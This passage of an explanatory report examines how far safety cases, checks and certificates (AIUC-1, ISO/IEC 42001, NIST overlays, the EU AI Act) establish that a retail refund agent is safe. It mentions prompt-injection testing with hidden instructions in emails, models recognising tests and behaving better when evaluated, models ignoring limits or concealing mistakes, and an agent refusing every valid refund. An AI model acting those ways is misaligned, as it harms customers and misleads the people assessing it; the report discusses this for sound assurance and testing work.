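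More elaborate methods have had similar trouble. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve techniques for NASA and found that nine of them could give implausible results. A technique that sometimes fails might still do better on average than unaided judgment, but its supporters would need experiments or historical studies to show this, and most had offered only a worked example. Graydon and Holloway concluded that these techniques need more validation before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

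Graydon surveyed measures including simple grades, probabilities and counts of defeaters, and found that none suited every use. He proposed an experiment that would randomly divide safety experts into two groups, give both the same evidence, and have only one group use a probability model. If that group's estimates were no closer together than the other group's, the model would not have reduced disagreement.

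Bloomfield and his co-author have also argued that no single measurement can capture confidence, according to *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024). The calculations can still help an author find the weakest claim and decide what to test next. Barrett and colleagues found that working out the estimates could improve the safety case even though the numbers were hard to defend. This evidence gives the shop good reason to use such numbers to rank its doubts, but not as a threshold for switching on the agent.

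### How researchers have adapted the method to AI

The refund argument above doesn't require the agent to pay valid refunds, which is a serious omission. An agent that refused every refund would satisfy the top claim, because it would never pay anything by mistake, but it would cheat every customer with a valid request.

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, try to prevent this kind of narrowness. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument weighs safety against other values such as fairness and privacy, connects the technical and social questions, and builds on established safety engineering. The researchers, who work at the University of York, lay it out in GSN with four sub-arguments:

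- The ethics argument explains how the operator made trade-offs between values and why the people affected can accept them. The shop would have to consider honest customers whom the agent turns away.
- The system safety argument covers the hazards of the whole system and the controls on them, including human oversight. Most of the refund argument belongs here.
- The purpose-specific model argument covers models that developers trained for one task. If the shop used a separate model to detect fraud, its training data and error rates would belong here.
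- The general-purpose model argument covers a model that developers built without a particular final system in mind, such as the language model inside the refund agent. The evidence comes from evaluations, independent audits and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

A claim in one sub-argument can change what another has to establish. If testing shows that the language model sometimes obeys hidden instructions, the system safety argument has to show that the refund tool limits the damage.

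Lee and colleagues approached AI safety cases by classifying existing work. Their taxonomy, published in January 2026, draws mainly on 112 studies and sorts claims, arguments and evidence into types. A safety case can use several types of argument at once:

| Type of argument | Why the system is safe enough | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Its safeguards work together | The order limit, the daily cap and staff approval together limit the loss |
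| Comparative | It is no worse than something else | The agent makes no more mistakes than the staff did last year |
| Risk-based | The estimated risk is acceptable | The expected loss is less than the shop can afford |
| Causal | Developers found and removed the cause of a failure | The refund tool now adds up all refunds on an order |
| Capability-oriented | It cannot do the harmful thing, or something prevents it | The refund tool can pay only the card used for the purchase |
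| Conformance | It follows an accepted standard | The agent meets every item on a payment checklist |

By my count, Lee and colleagues list 22 of the studies as containing explicit conformance arguments, and they inferred such arguments in about twice as many others.

A structured safety argument can treat compliance with a safety framework as a proxy for acceptable safety. One example has two premises: the system adheres to the framework, and no system that adheres to it poses unacceptable risks. It follows deductively that the system poses no unacceptable risks, but the argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. That premise would be false if, for example, the framework's checklist limited individual refunds but not their total.

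The other types also have hidden premises. Lee and colleagues found that comparative claims often name a baseline without establishing how safe the baseline is. The refund agent could match last year's staff and still lose too much money if the staff made many mistakes.

### Frontier models and deployed agents

A safety case for a frontier model helps the developer, and possibly a regulator, decide whether releasing the model would create an unacceptable risk of severe harm. Habli and colleagues call this "upstream" safety, because the argument concerns the model's capabilities before anyone has chosen a use for it. A "downstream" case covers a system with a defined purpose and setting, such as the refund agent.

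The top claim in the case that Barrett and colleagues studied is "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". It has two sub-claims. The first is that the model would not make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and the second is that the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack. This is an inability argument, which claims that the model is unable to cause the harm. The argument no longer holds once a model gains that ability. The developer then needs either a control argument, which claims that safeguards prevent the harm, or a trustworthiness argument, which claims that the model will not cause the harm even though it could.

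The shop's argument is mostly about control. The agent can issue a wrongful refund, so the shop relies on limits outside the model. It can also cap daily losses at the most it will accept. A frontier developer has no equivalent cap on the damage from a cyberattack, and has to consider many users and settings it cannot foresee. Barrett and colleagues add that standards for cars and aircraft software indicate how much assurance is enough for a given level of risk, but frontier AI has no such standard.

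The shop could use a vendor's frontier safety case as evidence about the model, but only for claims that match the shop's own hazards. A model that cannot help anyone attack a power grid may still follow instructions hidden in white text in a customer's email. The shop has to test for that with its own agent and refund tool, and the results would be of little use to the vendor in assessing the risk to power grids.

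## When is a passed check real evidence?

A passed check is evidence that an agent is safe only so far as safe agents pass it more often than unsafe ones. If both kinds pass equally often, a pass leaves a buyer exactly as confident as before. The likelihood ratio measures the difference:

likelihood ratio = P(pass given safe) ÷ P(pass given unsafe)

A pass carries no information if the ratio is 1, and it is a warning sign if the ratio is below 1. Edelman (2009) used Bayes' rule to derive the same condition for website seals in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones do.

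The likelihood ratio is easiest to use with odds. An 80% chance that an agent is adequate is odds of 4 to 1, and a pass multiplies those odds by the ratio.

### Three checks on the refund agent

Suppose the shop starts out 80% confident that its refund agent is adequate. The pass rates below are invented.

| Check | Passes if adequate | Passes if inadequate | Likelihood ratio | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
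|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A policy document exists | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 81% | 44% |
| An independent tester tries to break the refund limit | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 97% | 18% |
| The same test, after developers have tuned the agent to it | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 86% | 33% |

After a pass on the independent test, the odds are 4 × 9.5 = 38 to 1, which is a probability of 38/39, or 97%. A buyer who started at only 20%, perhaps because the vendor was unknown, would reach 70% with the same result.

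Almost any operator can produce a policy document, so having one is very weak evidence that an operator is careful. But careful operators rarely lack one, so its absence is much stronger evidence of carelessness. A checklist item like this can be worth keeping because it identifies the few operators who fail it.

In the third case the test hasn't changed, and adequate agents pass it as often as before. But the developers of an inadequate agent have seen the tester's attacks and blocked only those, leaving the underlying weakness in place. Testers usually address this by holding back some cases. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of when companies can rely on agents, used one group of cases to set the score above which a system's work would skip human review. It then froze that threshold and judged the system on 375 other cases. The shop's tester could keep half the attacks secret in the same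 way, but once the developers learn which of those succeeded, they can block them too.

The pass rate of inadequate agents is usually the hardest number to find. The shop can estimate it by planting faults, for example by giving the tester 20 copies of the refund tool, each with a different fault in the limit, mixed in with sound copies. If two of the faulty copies pass, the estimated pass rate is 0.10, at least for faults like those. Banks get error rates for some of their checks through back-testing, which compares a model's forecasts with what later happened.

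### What real certificates have been worth

The payment card industry requires online shops to pass regular remote security scans. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built a test shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a remote scanner could in principle detect, and ordered scans from six commercial services. None of the services certified the shop at first. The researchers then fixed only what each service demanded, and all six issued certificates with between 7 and 25 of the 29 flaws still in place. Four services had noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet but certified the shop anyway.

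This experiment shows which flaws can remain in a certified shop, but it doesn't give a likelihood ratio, because the researchers chose the flaws and never submitted a flawless shop. They also scanned 1,203 real shopping sites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them from certification. They assumed that most of these sites had passed their official scans, since banks require them to.

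Edelman's data do make it possible to calculate a ratio. He used ratings of about half a million popular websites from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites for spam, harmful downloads and scams. He then checked which sites held privacy seals from two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine.

| Seal | Share of trustworthy sites with the seal | Share of untrustworthy sites with the seal | Likelihood ratio |
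|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 874 of 516,183 | 50 of 13,198 | 0.45 |
| BBBOnLine | 284 of 516,182 | 3 of 13,199 | 2.4 |

A TRUSTe seal was therefore a reason to trust a site slightly less. The BBBOnLine figure is uncertain, since it depends on three bad sites and Edelman found no statistically significant effect in any of his regressions. Still, the difference is in the direction one would expect, because BBBOnLine evaluated applicants in detail, while TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments.

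TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the finding, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both could be true of a seal with a ratio of 0.45, because the ratio also depends on who applies, and dubious sites have more to gain from a seal. A better objection is that SiteAdvisor didn't test sites against the privacy rules TRUSTe was certifying, so the seal may have been decent evidence about privacy policies. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that visitors treat such seals as a general sign of good practice, and for that purpose the seal did badly.

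### Fifty checks with one cause

Suppose the shop has fifty records like the policy document, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.09. If the passes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 71, and the shop's confidence would rise from 80% to 99.6%. But if one team fills in every record from the same template, the records pass or fail together. Once the first passes, the other 49 will pass whether or not the agent is adequate, so confidence stays at the 81% it reached after the first pass.

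Most collections of records fall somewhere in between, but a shared cause limits how much evidence any of them can provide. Suppose one in five inadequate agents comes from a team that completes every record regardless of the facts. At least 20% of inadequate agents then pass everything, so the combined ratio can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.20 = 5. The shop's confidence can't rise above about 95%, however many records it has.

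Tests can also share a source of error. Graydon notes that a passed test may mislead because the developers tested the wrong version or used a faulty standard for judging results. If the shop's test script counts a refund to the wrong card as a success, every test that uses the script will contain the same mistake. Two of the services that Rahaman and colleagues hired ran on the same scanning infrastructure, so a shop that bought both certificates would have paid twice for one scan. Even six passes would not have ruled out every flaw, because none of the services noticed that the test shop accepted customers' login details over an unencrypted connection.

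Safeguards that depend on the same AI model may also fail together. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives hypothetical figures for a caregiver robot with three safety layers, which fail 5%, 10% and 8% of the time. If the failures were independent, all three layers would fail at once in 0.04% of cases. The example assumes 0.4%, ten times as often. Similarly, if the shop has a second copy of the refund agent's model review each refund, an email that fools the first copy may well fool the second. The limit in the refund tool doesn't share this weakness because it doesn't depend on the model.

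### No failures in 2,000 trials

A tester may report that the agent handled *n* requests without a single failure. The "rule of three" turns this into a limit on the failure rate, provided the trials are independent and representative of real use:

1. If the agent fails with probability *p* on each request, the chance of no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
2. Find the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time: (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
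3. Take logarithms: *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
4. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

If *n* trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons, some of whom were claiming operations with no deaths or complications.

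After 2,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.15%. A retailer with 10,000 refund requests a day could still have 15 failures a day. To support a claim that at most one refund in 10,000 goes to the wrong person, a tester would need 30,000 trials without a failure.

The rule also works for subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials, where researchers may want separate limits by age or sex. If only 60 of the 2,000 requests involved a foreign currency, the limit for those is 3/60, or 5%.

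Some statisticians object to using the limit as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution can backfire when the number is used in later decisions. A retailer that budgets for 15 failures a day is probably budgeting for too many. If it had considered every failure rate equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule would give an expected rate of 1/(*n* + 2), or about five failures a day. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. The paper recommends starting from what people know, such as the record of similar systems. That works for a budget, but the limit is safer for deciding whether to switch on a new agent, because little relevant experience exists and a vendor could choose an optimistic starting point.

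#### Why attack tests don't fit the rule

In the refund agent's safety case, testers hid instructions in 1,000 emails and sent each one three times. The formula should use *n* = 1,000 rather than 3,000, because an agent that resists an email once is more likely to resist it again. This makes the limit 0.3% instead of 0.1%.

Even the 0.3% limit is too optimistic. The rule requires trials that resemble a random sample of what the agent will face, and nobody can sample attacks that criminals haven't invented yet. Testers write the attacks they can think of, and if 1,000 test emails are variations on 40 ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 40 trials. The limit would then be 7.5%, and it would apply only to attacks based on ideas from the same source.

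Attackers also adapt. A thief who finds one email that works can send it 500 times, so there is no fixed *p* to estimate. The test can also overstate the failure rate, since deliberately nasty emails may cause more failures than a normal week's mail. It makes more sense to ask how likely these testers were to find a weakness if there was one. The shop can investigate this by planting faults and checking whether the testers find them.

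A clean result also depends on how hard anyone looked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were and how long researchers followed the patients. A customer whose refund went to someone else may take three weeks to complain, so a tester who counts failures on the evening of the trial would record that refund as a success.

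### Conditions for a strong check

Six conditions make it harder for an unsafe agent to pass.

| Condition | Weak check on the refund agent | Stronger check |
|---|---|---|
| It measures the property that matters | The tool rejects a single refund of $200.01 | The tool rejects any refund that takes an order's unapproved total above $200 |
| The data come from the running system | Someone reads a saved copy of the settings | A program reads yesterday's actual payments |
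| The checker is independent | The vendor picks and pays the tester | The buyer or an insurer picks and pays the tester |
| Faking costs more than complying | A manager signs a statement that the limit works | The payment firm supplies records that the shop can't edit |
| The scope matches the use | The agent passed at a shop that sells in one country | The agent passed with this shop's languages, currencies and tools |
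| The result is recent | The test predates the vendor's latest model | The tester repeats the test after every change of model or tool |

People who disagree about a check's value often disagree about which property it should be judged on. Healthcare Dive reported on a Harvard study of 4,400 US hospitals, some accredited by the Joint Commission, an independent body, and others reviewed by state agencies. For medical conditions, 30-day death rates were 10.2% in accredited hospitals and 10.6% in the others. For surgery, they were 2.4% in both groups. Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, replied that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve. That is fair to the accreditor, but a patient choosing a surgeon still needs evidence about surgery. In accreditation's defence, the other hospitals were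 also reviewed, so the figures can't show how accreditation compares with no review.

In early 2026, FedRAMP proposed an incentive for providers to generate their system diagrams from telemetry. It would have labelled any other diagrams "artisanal artifacts" that might be unreliable.

The best evidence on independence comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues sent other teams to repeat the measurements. For one air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but the repeat measurements showed 59% were over it. Even if every plant the auditors failed was over the limit, they must have passed at least 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%. The likelihood ratio was therefore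 at most about 1.13, and a pass raised the chance that a plant complied from 41% to 44% at best. Week-to-week variation in pollution could explain some of the disagreement, but it can hardly explain why 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned half of the 473 plants to a different system. Those plants couldn't choose their auditor, a central fund paid auditors a fixed fee, and other teams rechecked a random 20% of readings. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from using better auditors. The researchers couldn't tell how much each change contributed, so the result doesn't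 show that independence alone would be enough.

In their study, an audit under the old system often sold for less than it would cost to take the readings, which suggests that some auditors never took them. The new fee covered the cost of measuring, and the rechecks made it risky to invent a number. For any item on its checklist, the shop can likewise compare the work needed to install a safeguard with the work needed to produce a record of one.

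A check's scope can be too narrow even when the checker is honest and thorough. Six of the 35 flaws in the test shop concerned how it stored card numbers and passwords, which no remote scan can detect. The card industry covers these flaws with a questionnaire that merchants fill in themselves, and it requires on-site audits only of larger merchants.

The faster a system changes, the more recent a test result must be. FedRAMP's proposal would have let providers wait until the end of the following month to update their records after a significant change, so a change on 12 February might not appear until 31 March. If a vendor replaced the refund agent's model that day and waited until the deadline to record it, the shop could rely on tests of the old version for almost seven weeks.

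### When conformance is enough

Sometimes almost no unsafe system could meet a requirement, and conformance then settles the matter without a further argument.

A passed check can be real evidence when the property has a formal definition. For example, a shop's rule that refunds go only to the card used for the purchase means that two card numbers must match. If the refund tool compares them before every refund and blocks any mismatch, the shop has the property it wanted.

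A passed check can also be real evidence when people understand the failure well. Payment software sometimes pays twice because a request times out and the software sends it again. The standard fix is to give each request a unique number, so that repeating it doesn't trigger a second payment. A tester knows what to look for, and the shop doesn't need a new theory of why the fix works.

A stable technology can build up a record that justifies its checklist. Rushby observed in 2015 that investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to software that failed to meet its requirements, though they had traced some to faulty requirements. That record supports the standard aviation checklist even where nobody wrote down the reasons behind it.

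The refund agent's language model fits none of these cases. Nobody has a formal definition of reading a complaint correctly, attackers keep finding new ways to mislead models, and the vendor may replace this one next month. The shop can use a checklist for card matching and duplicate payments, and save its testers' time for the emails.

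## What do today's standards and certificates for AI agents establish?

A vendor trying to sell the shop a refund agent may offer a certificate as evidence, and the shop must work out what the certificate covers. AIUC-1 is a private certificate for AI agents, while ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for organisations that build or use AI. The US government is drafting sets of security controls for agents, and EU law gives legal weight to certain technical standards. The table places each of these on the four levels of checking, which start with a well-formed record, followed by a complete record, then telemetry and tests.

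| Scheme | What someone checks | Level | Who checks | What a buyer may infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A vendor's agent, its safeguards and the policies around it | Second to fourth | An accredited auditor and the certificate's issuer | The agent met the criteria in the configuration they examined |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Mostly second | A certification body | The vendor has a process for handling AI risks |
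| US control sets for agents | Nothing yet | None | Nobody | Nothing |
| EU harmonised standards | The legal requirements that the standard covers | Depends on the standard | Often the provider itself | The law presumes that the system meets those requirements |

### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a submission to an international body that monitors the financial system, reproduces the version of July 2026. It has 51 active requirements in six areas:

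| Area | Requirements | One that matters for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the agent's access to data by task and role |
| Security | 10 | Have outsiders test the agent with hostile input |
| Safety | 12 | List the agent's risks and grade their severity |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Log what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

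Each requirement has one or more controls. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for a service that helps companies prepare, puts the total at 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls. Some whole requirements are also optional, including human review of high-risk outputs and a way for users to pause or stop the agent. Staff approval of sensitive tool calls is an optional control. A certified refund agent may therefore issue refunds without a person approving them, so a shop that wants staff approval has to ask which options the vendor chose.

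AIUC illustrates its standard with a hypothetical agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The evidence builds up in four steps:

1. The vendor shows how it configured the tool's permissions and limits, and supplies records of the agent's tool calls.
2. An independent tester tries to make the agent take unauthorized actions, reach restricted data or make decisions outside its role.
3. A report records the pass criteria, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the risk that remains.
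4. The organisation using the agent decides whether it can accept that risk.

This is much better evidence than a policy document, but it might still miss the five $200 refunds on a $1,000 laptop. AIUC-1 calls for "rate limits and transaction caps" but doesn't specify the amounts or what to add up. A cap of $200 per refund and a limit of 100 refunds an hour would probably satisfy it. The tester would find the gap only if they thought to request several refunds on one order.

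### Which requirements can documents satisfy?

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that documentation alone can satisfy requirements in the certification's Safety and Society areas. He advises buyers to look at the specific testing behind both areas.

The July text supports his point about Society, whose two requirements concern cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. The main control for each is test results from the developer of the underlying model, so the refund agent's vendor could meet both by passing on another company's report. That seems reasonable for a shop, since the vendor is badly placed to test a model's knowledge of chemical weapons, but the shop learns nothing about refunds from the report.

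The Safety requirements are more mixed. A list of risks is just a document, and a vendor can meet the requirement for testing before deployment with records of its own tests. But three of the 12 Safety requirements call for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months for harmful outputs, outputs beyond its role and risks the customer has defined. Security has one requirement for outside testing, and Reliability has two, one on made-up answers and one on tool calls. In total, six of the 51 requirements call for a fourth-level check by someone other than the vendor.

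Accountability relies on documents more than the other categories do, and most of its 15 requirements concern plans, policies or records of decisions. For example, the vendor needs a plan for when the agent's false statements cost customers a lot of money. A written plan may be enough to pass, but the shop would learn more if staff rehearsed stopping all refunds and timed how long it took.

### Who audits, tests and insures

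Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a certification process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff first look for gaps in the vendor's safeguards and documents and help close them. AIUC then runs the technical tests, and an outside firm carries out the audit. Schellman was the first firm AIUC accredited to do these audits. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* offers only the audit of operational controls, which covers governance, policies and processes. According to Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation, auditors have to review production code, settings and logs, so part of the audit would reach the third level.

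AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the results. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from a company that sells customer service agents, says the certificate lasts 12 months and requires tests at least every three months to stay valid. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest quarterly results separately.

The vendor chooses the auditor, the agent to be certified, and which of the agent's tools and data flows are in scope. Audit firms compete for repeat business, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Auditors in Gujarat had a similar incentive and passed most plants that exceeded the pollution limit. AIUC-1 reduces this risk by having AIUC run the tests instead of the auditor the vendor chose. But AIUC first helps the vendor prepare, and if that help reveals what the tests contain, a pass is much weaker evidence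 that the agent is safe.

AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents. Zeltser considers this the most consequential feature of the design, because one company writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares it to companies paying the agencies that rate their debt, a practice that contributed to inflated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly, so it has a reason to be strict.

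Their reply is partly convincing, since a credit rating agency doesn't normally pay when a bond defaults. But the strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much of the loss it bears and how many certified vendors buy its insurance. An insurer can also use exclusions and payout limits to reduce what it pays while still certifying the agent. And the incentive applies only to losses that lead to claims, so a refund agent that turned away honest customers might never cost its insurer anything.

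AIUC told the financial body about its own commercial interest in outside assurance, and said that reliance on a few assurance providers could produce "correlated false confidence". It also wrote that certification should not imply a guarantee of safety. Buyers should probably give these concessions some weight, because they go against AIUC's interest.

### What UiPath's certificate leaves open

UiPath (2026), which sells software for automating office work, announced its AIUC-1 certification on 9 March. It said outside evaluators had tested three of its products across more than 2,000 risk scenarios, with Schellman as the auditor. In *AIUC-1 certification*, the company's security chief lists risks including prompt injection, data leaks and agents that exceed their authority.

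The announcement gives no pass rate, pass mark or model versions, and does not describe the tests' contents or any failures. The Cloud Security Alliance's public *STAR Registry Listing for UiPath* (2026) adds the standard's version (1.0) and a date (26 February), but no scope or results. The figure of 2,000 shows that the testers put in some effort, but not what they found. Even 2,000 clean results would not justify using the rule of three to estimate a failure rate, because evaluators wrote the scenarios themselves.

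Another difficulty is that one of the certified products, UiPath Agents, is a tool customers use to build their own agents. A shop that used it to build a refund agent would write the instructions, connect its own order records and set its own limits. UiPath's evaluators could not have tested that agent before the shop built it. They may have tested safeguards that every agent on the platform shares, such as filters for hostile text, and the certificate would be useful evidence about those.

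The certification seems to show that the three products met AIUC's criteria in early 2026 and that someone outside UiPath tried to break them. UiPath makes a broader claim, that it validates that its agents "operate safely and securely in real-world business environments". UiPath also helped develop the standard as a founding technical contributor. This is common in standards work and doesn't show that anyone weakened the requirements, but it is another reason to ask for the full report. UiPath directs customers to its online Trust Center for compliance documents.

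### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to run its AI work. Schellman, which audits against both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as covering the whole organisation and AIUC-1 as covering a specific deployment.

If the refund agent's vendor holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an auditor has found that the vendor assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses them and reviews its decisions. The vendor could follow these procedures and still ship an agent with no limit on total refunds per order, perhaps because it judged split refunds unlikely. The certificate makes it more likely that someone considered this risk and that the shop can find out who, but it doesn't establish that their judgment was right.

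Firms that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 face more outside scrutiny than AIUC's auditors do. National accreditation bodies in several countries oversee these firms, whereas AIUC accredits the auditors for its own standard. In 2025 BSI published ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for the competence and rigour of firms that audit AI management systems. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a buyer better-supervised evidence about the vendor, while an AIUC certificate gives less independent evidence about the agent. Zeltser recommends asking for both certificates, and UiPath holds both.

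### The US government's work on agents

On 17 February 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, launched a programme to promote industry standards for agents, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into agent security and identity. The launch notice, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, presented the programme as a way to build confidence in agents and speed their adoption. The programme's web page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), promised voluntary guidelines but no certificate.

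A separate project that NIST began in 2025, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), comes closer to a checklist. An overlay adapts controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalog of security and privacy controls, to one kind of system, much as an OSCAL profile selects controls for a particular setting. NIST proposed five overlays, including one for single agents and one for systems of several agents working together. The shop would need the multi-agent overlay if its refund agent consulted another agent about fraud.

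NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still described both agent overlays as proposed on 20 October 2026. The project took that name the same day, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The only overlay text on the page was an annotated outline for predictive AI that NIST had posted in January. A vendor cannot yet meet the agent overlays, so a buyer has reason to doubt any vendor that claims to.

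Even if the overlays were finished, they would not cover all of the refund agent's safety case. NIST focuses them on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and an agent could satisfy all three while misreading the returns policy and overpaying every customer.

Other parts of the work have moved faster. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) is the second post in a NIST series on how agents prove who they are and what they are allowed to do. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agent systems, with comments open until 18 December. The shop's testers could immediately sort their 1,000 hostile emails into the draft's categories to see which kinds of attack they had never tried.

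### The European route

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, accuracy and human oversight. A provider can meet them in its own way or follow a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system conforming to it meets the requirements the standard covers. Authorities can still challenge the presumption with evidence.

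A finished standard doesn't give a presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it, so a buyer should check for that citation before relying on a vendor's claim to follow "the European standard". ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give the presumption either, unless the Commission cites a European version of it.

The presumption of conformity settles a legal question but adds no evidence of its own. If a standard requires only a written procedure, a provider may gain the presumption with a second-level check. If the standard requires tests, the presumption rests on those tests. Providers carry out the assessment themselves for most uses that the Act lists as high-risk.

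Under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, the high-risk rules start no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and no later than 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent would probably fall outside both groups, because the Act's list doesn't include ordinary retail. Its vendor would mainly have to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system. A bank that used a similar agent to decide on loans would have to prove much more.

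### What survives a change of model, prompt or tool

UiPath added a new model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, to its Agents product on 7 August 2026, five months after announcing its certificate. A day earlier, it introduced a preview feature that lets agents run custom code as a tool. UiPath's release notes, *August 2026* (2026), do not mention a new test of either, but such notes rarely would. Outside tests take place every three months, so an agent could run on a new model for most of that time before being tested.

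AIUC-1 does require the vendor to decide which changes need formal approval, put someone in charge of each and run its own tests before release. The suggested list of changes includes a new model, material changes to the main prompt and the addition or removal of guardrails, but not new tools. AIUC-1 also suggests approval for other changes that move performance on tests by 10% or more. That threshold is far too coarse for the refund agent. A tenfold rise in wrong payments, from one in 10,000 to ten in 10,000, would lower the share of correct payments only from 99.99% to 99.9%.

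AIUC's advice to financial firms is stricter than its suggested list. It recommends reassessment after changes to tools, permissions, memory or spending authority, as well as to models and prompts. It also prefers targeted retests where a firm can show that the change left the rest of the system untouched. For the refund agent, this might work as follows:

| Change | Evidence that probably still holds | Tests to repeat |
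|---|---|---|
| New model | The refund tool rejects payments over the limit | Hidden instructions, matching of orders, reading of the returns policy |
| New prompt | The refund tool rejects payments over the limit | Any behaviour that depends on the prompt |
| New tool that issues store credit | The refund tool's own limit | Total value the agent can give away on one order |

Adding a new tool can let an agent do damage even though it still passes every old test. An agent limited to $200 refunds could use a new store-credit tool to issue $800 in credit, because the refund limit doesn't cover store credit. The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, which leaves the provider to judge whether adding such a tool counts as a substantial modification.

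The shop should therefore ask for a list of the models, prompts and tools that the auditor examined and compare it with what the vendor runs now. The list won't cover changes the shop makes itself. AIUC wrote that a provider's certificates do not by themselves show that a customer has configured a particular use properly.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these schemes treat good behaviour during an assessment as a sign of good behaviour afterwards. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates the most capable AI models, proposed a different starting point. An assessor surveys a model's record of misbehaviour and then asks whether that record understates the risk. For the refund agent, the assessor would collect cases in which the same model had ignored limits or concealed mistakes, whether in tests or in other companies' products. The assessor would then consider how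 much misbehaviour people could have missed, which a list of passed controls does not prompt anyone to do. A shop could not treat the result as a pass, and would still need to test the limits it sets for its own agent.

One reason a record may look too good is that models can sometimes detect tests and may then behave more carefully than they would in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

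An agent's ability to recognise a test can greatly weaken a certificate as evidence. In the earlier example, a pass on an independent test raised the shop's confidence from 80% to 97%, because only 10% of inadequate agents passed. Now suppose an inadequate agent recognises the test in 40% of cases and always behaves well when it does. Its pass rate becomes 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.46. The likelihood ratio drops from 9.5 to 0.95 ÷ 0.46, or about 2.1, so a pass raises the shop's confidence only to 89%.

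These figures are invented, and a model that recognises a test does not necessarily change its behaviour. A test of the refund limit remains sound because the refund tool rejects $200.01 whether or not the model recognises the test. Tests with hostile emails are less reliable, because a model that detects signs of a test may process a strange message more carefully than usual. The shop can make those tests harder to spot by mixing them with real emails during normal trading, with the payment firm ready to cancel any resulting refunds.

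## How does compliance turn into box-ticking?

Box-ticking means producing a required record without having the safeguard or knowledge it is supposed to document. Companies and public bodies did this long before any AI model could recognise that it was being tested.

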